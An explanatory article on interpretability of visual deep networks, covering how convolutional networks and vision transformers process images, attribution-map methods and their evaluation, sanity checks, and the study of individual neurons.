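# Interpretability of visual perception in deep neural networks for safety and robustness

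## How vision networks work and what explaining them means

Interpretability of visual perception is the study of how a deep neural network gets from an image to an answer. The network is a long chain of simple numerical operations. Its settings, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer, and a person can learn almost nothing about how the network works by reading through millions of them. Researchers therefore build tools to find out which parts of an image a network uses, which properties of the image it represents, and how it computes an output from them.

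Research on interpreting vision networks is about as old as the success of deep learning. In 2012 AlexNet, an early deep network for images, beat all earlier methods on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Two years later Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published pictures showing that its early layers detect edges and its later layers detect more complex patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the research from there to the "Circuits" programme of 2020, which treated a vision network as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms, and then to language models, which now get most of the attention.

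Two designs matter for what follows. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers have done so since.

### One image through a convolutional network

A colour photograph of a cow in a pasture, 224 pixels on each side, enters a vision network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel.

The basic operation is to slide a filter, a small grid of weights, over the image. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses an image of 32 × 32 pixels as an example. A filter that covers 5 × 5 pixels in three colours has 75 weights. At each position the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, then adds up the products and a constant. The resulting number is large where the patch of image resembles the filter. A filter of width 5 fits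 into 28 positions along a row of 32, so one filter yields a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called an activation map. Six filters yield six maps, and the next layer slides its own filters over all six at once. Between layers the network applies a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear one.

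The network learns its filters during training, and nobody specifies what they should detect. Filters in the first layer often match edges at a particular angle or pairs of opposing colours. Deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters, and are harder to visualise.

The cow photograph fits ResNet-50, one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced. Its first layer applies 64 filters and moves them two pixels at a time, which leaves maps of 112 × 112. Further stages shrink the maps to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions on a side, while the number of maps grows to 2,048. The network averages each of these last maps into one number. A final layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores, or logits, one for "ox", one for "beach wagon" and so on. The softmax function converts logits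 $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

ResNets also have shortcuts, which add the input $x$ of a block of layers to the function $F(x)$ that the block computes, so the output is $F(x) + x$. Kaiming He and colleagues added them because deeper plain networks were harder to train. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), and shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error rate to 25.03%. The addition later proved convenient for decomposing networks into parts.

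### The same image through a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted the transformer, a design from machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the cow photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, 14 along each side, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a vector, the patch token, which also has 768 entries in ViT-Base, the smallest of their models. The network adds a learned position vector to each token, because the tokens don't otherwise record where their patches were in the image. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

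These 197 vectors pass through 12 layers, and each layer has two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. The weight that token $t$ gives to token $t'$ depends on how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

$$A_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

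where $d$ is the length of the query. Token $t$ then receives the sum of all the values, weighted by $A$. ViT-Base does this 12 times in parallel in every layer, in units called attention heads. The second step is a small two-layer network (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) that processes each token on its own. As in a ResNet, the layer adds the result of each step to what was there before:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

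Here $z_\ell$ stands for all the tokens after layer $\ell$, MSA for the combined attention heads, and LN for a rescaling step. At the end, a classifier computes the logits from the class token alone.

Because each step only adds to the class token, its final value is its starting vector plus everything the attention heads and MLPs added. We can therefore measure how much a single head contributed to the score for "ox", as several methods in later sections do.

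The two designs build in different assumptions about images. A convolutional filter processes only a small neighbourhood and works the same way at every position. A ViT has almost none of this built in. Any patch token can draw on any other from the first layer, and the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy when training data is limited. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, their ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. After pretraining on 303 million labelled images, the largest ViT reached 88.55% on ImageNet, ahead of the best convolutional networks of the time. This flexibility also makes ViTs harder to interpret, because a patch token deep in the network still corresponds to a position in the image but may carry information from elsewhere.

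### What the training signal teaches

A network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Much of what researchers find inside the network depends on the loss.

In supervised training, the network learns from images that people have labelled. The loss for each image is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The ResNet above learned from 1.28 million such images. The loss rewards a feature only if it helps separate the 1,000 classes, whether that feature is the shape of a cow or the grass under it.

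Self-supervised training uses no labels. Meta's DINO family of models uses two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher. Both get large and small crops of the same image, and the student has to reproduce the teacher's output even when it sees only a small crop. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) describes how gradient descent updates the student, while the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. If the student sees only a cow's leg and the teacher sees the whole cow, the student has to represent what the two crops have in common to match the teacher's output.

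The largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters and the largest DINOv3 model 6.7 billion, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). *UltraBench 2* (2026) puts DINOv3's training set at 1.689 billion images, which its developers selected from public Instagram posts. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in long training runs of models above roughly 300 million parameters, the patch tokens got worse at describing their own patches, even though the same training is meant to improve the model's representation of the whole image. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the student's table of similarities between all pairs of patches close to that of an earlier teacher, from before the decline. The resulting patch tokens suit tasks such as outlining objects or estimating depth, without any further training of the network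 itself.

Image-text training uses captions from the web. CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that learned together from 400 million pairs of images and texts. Each encoder outputs a vector. In a batch of $N$ pairs, training pulls the vector of each image towards that of its own caption and away from the other $N-1$ captions. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

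$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

and a matching term runs from captions to images. SigLIP replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, so that each of the $N^2$ combinations becomes a separate yes-or-no question: do these two belong together? Either way the trained model can classify without a fixed list of classes. A user writes "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a horse", encodes both, and picks whichever lies closer to the image. OpenAI found CLIP, used in this manner, much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy.

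The shared space makes such a model easier to explain because it lets researchers compare a direction inside the image encoder with words. DINO models have no such space unless someone adds one afterwards.

### The vocabulary of explanation

An activation is the number a unit in a network outputs for a given image, or the vector of these numbers at one layer. A neuron is a single unit of a layer. In a convolutional network, a neuron is one channel, which consists of a filter and the map it produces. After averaging each map, the last stage of ResNet-50 represents the cow photograph as a vector $h$ of 2,048 activations, one per neuron.

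A feature is a property of the image that the network represents. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, written as a vector $\phi$. The product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. A feature might line up with a single neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have shifted their attention from neurons to directions. The idea that features are directions is still a working hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list considerable support for it as well as clear counterexamples, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

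The gradient measures how fast one number changes as another changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Explanations more often use the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels, $\partial z_{\text{ox}} / \partial x_i$, which measures how sensitive the score for "ox" is to a small change in pixel $i$.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. To test whether ResNet-50 represents grass, one collects activations $h$ for photographs with and without grass and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ separates them. If this works, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but later layers may still ignore it. A probe with enough free parameters can also fit almost any labels, so John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 to train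 the same probe on random labels and measure how much better it does on the real task.

Ablation removes or overwrites an activation to see what changes in the output. One can set a neuron to zero or to its average over many images. One can also remove only a direction, for instance the grass direction $w$ that the probe found:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If removing the grass direction lowers the "ox" logit, that direction contributed to the logit, though the removal may also have erased information about something other than grass. An unchanged logit is harder to interpret because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

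### Where, what and how

A request to explain why a network labelled a photograph "ox" can mean different things. Someone may want to know where in the image the evidence lay, which an attribution map shows as a heat map over the pixels. If the map marks the lower half of the photograph, it still leaves open which property of that half counted, such as the colour green, the texture of grass, or something closer to "farmland". Probes, neurons and learned features address this second question. A third question is how the network computed a higher score from the grass, including which layers detected it and what they combined it with. Answering this means finding a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out the step. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. Barez and colleagues make this point about heat maps, which show influential regions but not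 how the network represents them or uses them across its layers.

Explanations can also look convincing and be wrong. Suppose the heat map for the cow photograph highlights the animal, but replacing only the pasture with sand makes the "ox" score collapse, while hiding only the animal hardly changes it. The map is plausible, meaning that it fits what people expect, but it is not faithful, because it does not show what drove the output. This example is invented, but Barez and colleagues cite findings that some attribution methods give much the same map even after the network's weights are changed.

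The pasture here is a spurious cue, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make the label true. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model err, often by a change that people hardly notice.

### Why safety researchers look at vision, and whether they need to

A network that recognises cows by the grass around them will pass any test in which the cows stand on grass. Barez and colleagues argue for examining a network's internals because two models can agree on every test input while one relies on robust features and the other on shortcuts, and the difference may show only after deployment. This is harmless with cows, but vision networks also help to read scans and steer cars. Siméoni and colleagues list pathology slides, medical imaging and robotics among the uses of pretrained vision models. One pretrained network often serves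 many of these purposes, so a flaw in it can affect several applications.

Frontier AI models, the most capable general systems, also take images as input. The most common way to build a language model that can process images is to connect a vision encoder such as CLIP to the language model through a small bridge network, according to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025). The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so it has no access to details that the encoder drops or distorts.

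Whether vision needs interpretability research of its own remains an open question. One objection to calls for such work on safety grounds is that there is no obvious reason a method that solves the problem for language would fail for images. On this view, someone should check that the method carries over, but the main obstacle is showing that looking inside networks is useful for anything at all, and studying more kinds of input does not help with that.

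Part of the reason to study vision models separately from language models is that their inputs differ. A researcher can translate a language model's inner states back into words because the model starts from a fixed vocabulary, but patches of pixels have no such vocabulary. Attention in most language models runs only backwards over the text, whereas in a ViT it runs in all directions. Defenders of separate work add that general lessons may be easier to learn from images. Image models do impressive things at a fraction of the size of language models. People also have few ready-made names for visual properties, which makes it harder to read familiar categories into a network that uses different ones.

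The published evidence is mixed on whether interpretability methods for language models also work for vision. Lin and colleagues conclude that these methods extend to multimodal models with "moderate adjustments", but that putting visual embeddings into terms people understand requires new methods. The strongest evidence for transfer is *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in which researchers mapped visual tokens onto features already found and labelled in a language model, and so avoided training and labelling a separate set for vision. However, how well this worked for particular places in an image depended on the vision encoder. DINOv2 did far better than CLIP, a difference that studying text would not have revealed. Circuit analysis was slower to reach vision. According to *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), the leading methods for tracing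 connections between components had been developed and tested only on language models when that work began, and it was not yet known whether they would yield faithful circuits in vision. As late as October 2026, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) called this kind of analysis for ViTs "still emerging".

Much of the machinery does seem to transfer, as the objection says, but it doesn't seem to follow that only a sanity check remains. The objection's demand for usefulness is harder to dismiss. Barez and colleagues themselves say that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. Vision is a reasonable place to test it because the field has a long record of deployed systems and documented failures.

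## Maps of which pixels mattered

An attribution map is a heat map that scores each part of an image for its contribution to a network's output. Researchers have devised many ways to compute these maps, and different methods often produce conflicting maps for the same network and image.

### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

The oldest approach takes the gradient of the class score $F_c$ with respect to each pixel and ignores its sign:

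$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The gradient takes one backward pass through the network to compute, but it measures how sensitive the "ox" score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to the score. When the network is already very confident that an image shows an ox, a small change to any one pixel may barely affect the score. The gradient is then close to zero even for the pixels that made the score high, a problem known as saturation.

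Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. Let the baseline be 0, which represents the absence of any evidence. An input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and only $x$ could have caused this change. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and the gradient method gives $x$ no credit.

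Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the entire change in the output. For photographs, the baseline is usually a black image, and the integral is approximated by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path.

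The scores always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

If the black image gets an "ox" probability near 0 and the photograph gets 0.9, the pixel scores sum to about 0.9. This property, completeness, fixes the total but not how to divide it among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller along the whole path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

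They also prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only Integrated Gradients always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews proofs of this kind and points out that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the proofs don't establish that Integrated Gradients is the correct method, although they are sometimes taken to. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for a black pixel, so the black patches on a cow get no credit however much the network relies on them.

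Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, and maps made from them look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. VarGrad takes their variance instead.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going all the way back to the pixels. That layer holds a stack of maps $A^k$, one per channel $k$, and each map still has a rough spatial layout. Grad-CAM computes how much the class score depends on each channel by averaging the gradient over all $Z$ positions in the map, and then adds up the maps with these averages as weights:

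$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class.

In ResNet-50, the class score is a sum of the averages of the final 7 × 7 maps, each multiplied by a class weight $w_k$. The gradient at every position is therefore $w_k/49$, and so is $\alpha_k^c$. Grad-CAM carries out the network's final sum separately at each position, before averaging discards the layout. The heat map is coarse because each of the 49 positions becomes a square of 32 × 32 pixels. The value of each square may also depend on pixels well outside it.

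The classifier in a vision transformer reads only the class token, not a final sum over positions. The patch tokens that leave the last layer therefore do not affect the logits, and their gradient is zero. Users of Grad-CAM instead take the patch tokens that enter the last layer, arrange them in a grid and treat them as feature maps.

### Hiding parts of the image

Gradients predict the effect of a tiny change to the image, but one can also measure the effect of a large change directly. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded how far the class score fell at each position. This method, called occlusion, is easy to understand but misses redundant evidence. If the image contains two cows, hiding only one may leave the "ox" score unchanged.

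RISE hides many regions at once. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks $m_1, \dots, m_N$, which keep some regions and blank out the rest, and runs the network on each result. Pixel $j$ then gets the score

$$s_j = \frac{\sum_n m_n(j)\, F_c(m_n \odot x)}{pN}$$

Here $m_n(j)$ is 1 if mask $n$ leaves pixel $j$ visible and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the average share of masks that leave a pixel visible. The result is roughly the average "ox" score over the masked images in which pixel $j$ was visible. LIME, a related method, switches irregular patches of the image on and off and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

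All three need only the network's outputs, so they work on any architecture, even if the model's weights are secret. However, they are slow. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 11 seconds per image for occlusion and 0.67 seconds for RISE, compared with 0.02 seconds for SmoothGrad.

### Following attention and relevance through a transformer

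Transformers compute attention weights anyway, and it is tempting to read these as an explanation. Attention rollout multiplies them together across layers. With $A_L$ as the attention matrix of layer $L$, averaged over heads, and $I$ as the identity matrix, which accounts for the shortcut around each attention step, the rule is

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The map is the class token's row of the final matrix. The formula doesn't depend on the class, so rollout produces the same map for "ox" as for "horse". It also leaves out the values that attention moves around and everything the MLPs do.

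Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit of one class and passes it backwards through the network as relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays roughly constant from layer to layer. In simple ReLU networks without bias terms, one common version of LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input.

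Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies the attention weights $A$ by the values $V$, and both depend on the image. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives half of the product's relevance to each. It then passes $A$'s share back through the softmax, which it treats as locally linear, and splits the result equally between queries and keys. In 2021, Chefer and colleagues had instead weighted attention maps by their gradients, which makes the result specific to a class.

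Researchers are still revising these rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions ignored the relevance that flows to the position vectors that a ViT adds to its tokens. One test removes the lowest-ranked parts of an image first, and a good map should leave the prediction intact for longer. Including the position vectors' relevance improved results on this test by 3.97 points on average across three transformer sizes. In a second test, which removes the highest-ranked parts first, the revised method was slightly worse than AttnLRP in half the cases.

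### Maps from networks that have learned nothing

A map that outlines the cow may not explain what the network did, because an edge detector also outlines the cow without using the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until every layer was random, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

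When the weights were random, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, as they should. The maps hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values when passing backward through each ReLU, or for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. Someone who used either of these last two methods to debug a network on these images would have seen much the same map from a network that could not classify anything.

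Whether Integrated Gradients passed the test depended on how the maps were compared. In a map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to about zero almost at once. The bird probably stayed visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and a baseline, which puts the bird's outline in the map whatever the network does. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and also found a rank correlation near zero once the last layer was random.

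Researchers also disagree about what failing a sanity check means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes depends on the task. The experiments used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed. In an ordinary photograph with one prominent object, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object because there is little else to highlight.

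This makes the original test less useful for ranking methods in general. But if a map stays the same on the images someone cares about when a random network replaces the trained one, that is still evidence against the map. And passing the test doesn't show that a map is faithful, since a map can depend on the weights and still show their effect incorrectly.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

To test faithfulness more directly, one can check whether the pixels with high scores really influence the output. *RISE* (2018), the paper that introduced the random-mask method, also introduced the two most common tests. The deletion test replaces pixels with a neutral fill-in, highest score first, and tracks the probability of the class. The insertion test starts from an image that consists entirely of the fill-in and adds the real pixels back in the same order. If $x^{(k)}_{\text{del}}$ and $x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}$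 are the images after $k$ of $N$ steps, the results are

$$\text{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{del}}\big), \qquad \text{ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}\big)$$

A good map has a low deletion score because the probability drops early, and a high insertion score because the probability recovers early. Neither test relies on human judgment about which parts of the image the network should have used.

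A photo of a cow with a few thousand black pixels scattered over it looks unlike anything in ImageNet. If the "ox" score falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence the network relied on, or it may only be that the network handles such unusual images poorly. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, before the tests became standard.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of fill-in matters. It scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images, using fill-ins including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed with the fill-in, both for the ResNet-50 and for a ViT. The ranking in the insertion test was steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. Methods that do well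 on insertion may therefore be those that bring the image back towards the training distribution fastest.

Even for a linear model, different maps are correct under different definitions of "removing a pixel". Suppose the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero (black) removes $w_i x_i$ from the output, so the best maps are those that rank pixels by this product, which include Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE. Adding random noise to the pixel instead changes the output by an amount that depends on $w_i$ but not $x_i$, so the best maps are then the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

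None of the usual fill-ins for deleted pixels both removed the information and kept the image similar to the network's training data. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each network, an image that sets the activations of the second-to-last layer to zero. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) addressed the same problem with a deletion test that keeps the altered images within the network's training distribution. In its comparison of 23 methods, Integrated Gradients could outperform both Grad-CAM-type and masking methods, and the sign of the scores mattered more than researchers had assumed.

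Another common test leaves the image unaltered and checks whether the high scores fall on the labelled object. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, this test penalises a map that correctly highlights the grass. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that real photographs have no known correct explanation, because nobody knows in advance which cues the network learned. It therefore uses simple shapes placed on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, where the background cannot predict the label.

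### Comparisons on vision transformers

The largest recent deletion and insertion comparison for ViTs comes from Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged over a black, a grey and a blurred fill-in, which reduces the dependence on any one of them. These are their results for ViT-B/16 and its predicted class:

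| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad (gradients of attention) | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| TIS (removes patch tokens) | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| AHA (trained explainer) | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

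AHA, Schinagl and colleagues' own method, is a second network that learns to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. This training partly explains its lead, although they report gains on other measures too. AHA also builds on DINOv3, so the crisp outlines in its maps may come partly from what DINOv3 represents about objects rather than from what the classifier used. TIS has a similar but smaller advantage, since it finds important patches by removing them.

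Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven transformers. None of the methods was their own, so their benchmark is the more neutral one, but it is smaller, with 1,000 images and a single random seed. On ViT-B/16, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box around the object for 93% of images, the best result of any method. The figure was 83% for AttnLRP and 64% each for Integrated Gradients and attention rollout. A random point would fall inside the box about 61% of the time, because the objects are large and central. On a stricter measure, the share of a map's total score that lies within the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM reached 0.56, compared with 0.18 for a random map.

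So Grad-CAM is the best method on ViT-B/16 at pointing to the object, but the worst in the table above at ordering pixels for deletion. Integrated Gradients barely beats chance at pointing but orders pixels much better. Differences in set-up may explain some of this, but the criteria also measure different things. A coarse blob over the cow locates it well but is a poor guide to which of its pixels the network needed.

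Results from one architecture are also a weak guide to another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by the pointing test on each of the eight networks, and the average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, the share of Grad-CAM's score inside the outline fell to 0.27. AttnLRP had no suitable rules for six of the seven transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) explains that each family of methods relies on assumptions about the architecture that do not hold for a sufficiently different network.

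The results also depend on how the network was trained. In *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), AttnLRP's peak fell on the object in 58% of images with a supervised ViT-B/16, but in only 37% with a ViT of the same size trained with DINO. The paper's own method, also called DAVE, reached 60% and 51% respectively.

Attention rollout does badly in almost every evaluation. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed patches from ImageNet images, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and measured faithfulness as the difference between the two curves. Rollout scored 0.27, LRP scored 0.34, and BiCAM, the paper's own method, scored 0.38.

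Faithfulness correlation, a popular measure, could not separate the methods in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. It hides random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the network's output matches the total score the map gave them. Every average lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for individual images varied by more than 0.2. A higher score on this measure with the standard settings is therefore probably not evidence that a new method is better.

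### When the map moves and the prediction stays

A small change to an image often alters the map much more than the prediction. When Wróbel and colleagues rotated images by 5 degrees and shifted them by a few pixels, the maps from AttnLRP and LeGrad highlighted different parts of the object. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes unstable gradients as the main weakness of gradient-based methods in deep transformers.

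Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, can be very unstable on vision transformers. It weights positions by a fraction whose denominator can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other. Nishankar and colleagues measured how far maps moved when the input changed slightly. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ averaged 17.2, compared with 1.9 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for RISE, although it was among the steadiest methods on ResNet-50. Attention rollout averaged only 0.09 on ViT-B/16, but this is expected because its maps were almost flat and barely responded to the image.

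People can also exploit this instability. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues showing that explanations can be manipulated. Someone can change an image or a model so that the map looks quite different while the prediction stays the same. This can happen because the prediction is the value of a function at one point, whereas most maps depend on the function's slope or on intermediate steps. Many functions have the same value at a point but different slopes there.

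A map is weak evidence when it comes from someone who benefits from how it looks. A vendor's heat map that highlights the lung in a chest X-ray, for example, doesn't establish that the network used the lung. An auditor can get better evidence by computing maps from the deployed weights with more than one method, on images the vendor did not choose. Even these maps are best treated as hypotheses about the network, which the auditor can test by changing the highlighted region and measuring the output.

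## What single neurons respond to

An attribution map shows which region of the cow photograph influenced the network's output, but not which property of that region mattered. To find the property, researchers examine units inside the network. Neurons are the obvious place to start because each one outputs a number for every image, or, in a convolutional network, a map of numbers that researchers usually reduce to its maximum or average.

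### Two ways to display a neuron

One can run a large collection of images through the network and look at the few that activate a neuron most. These images are ordinary photographs, so people recognise what is in them. But when several properties occur together, the images don't show which one the neuron responds to. If the nine strongest images all show cows in pastures, the neuron may respond to cows, to horns or to the colour green.

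Feature visualisation creates a new image instead. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's activation fastest. This procedure is gradient ascent. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. If $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ for image $x$, the objective is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[a_n(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

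The regulariser $R(x)$ penalises images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. The symbol $\tau$ stands for a small random shift, rotation or rescaling, so the image has to activate the neuron on average across these changes. Without such constraints, the ascent tends to end in fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but that people can't interpret. The constraints can lead it to recognisable eyes, fur or wheels instead, so some of what makes the picture look natural comes from the regulariser and not from the neuron.

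*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compares the images that most activate a neuron with an image optimised to activate it. For one neuron, the top-activating images showed baseballs, while the optimised image showed stripes. For another, the top-activating photographs showed buildings, and it was unclear whether the neuron responded to the buildings or to the sky behind them. An optimised image can help separate what activates a neuron from what usually appears alongside it, because the image contains only what raises the activation.

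Researchers can also use visualisations to design experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes maps that visualise hundreds of thousands of examples of neurons acting together. One atlas suggested that a classifier distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the network 45% of the time.

### Naming neurons automatically

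A large vision network has tens of thousands of neurons, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues automated the job in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, their method enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and keeps only the pixels where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5% across the whole collection. It then compares this mask $M_n(x)$ with the pixels $L_c(x)$ that people marked as concept $c$:

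$$\text{IoU}_{n,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_n(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_n(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This ratio is the intersection over union. Suppose a neuron's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, grass covers 3,000, and 600 pixels belong to both. The union is 3,400 pixels, so the score is 0.18. The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest score, provided the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size can reach it while sharing less than 8% of their area.

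Bau and colleagues also found that, in the networks they studied, individual neurons matched human concepts much more often than arbitrary directions in activation space did. They tested this by rotating a layer's activation space at random, which preserves all the information but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. The rotated layer could still separate the classes as well as before, but far fewer of its directions matched a concept.

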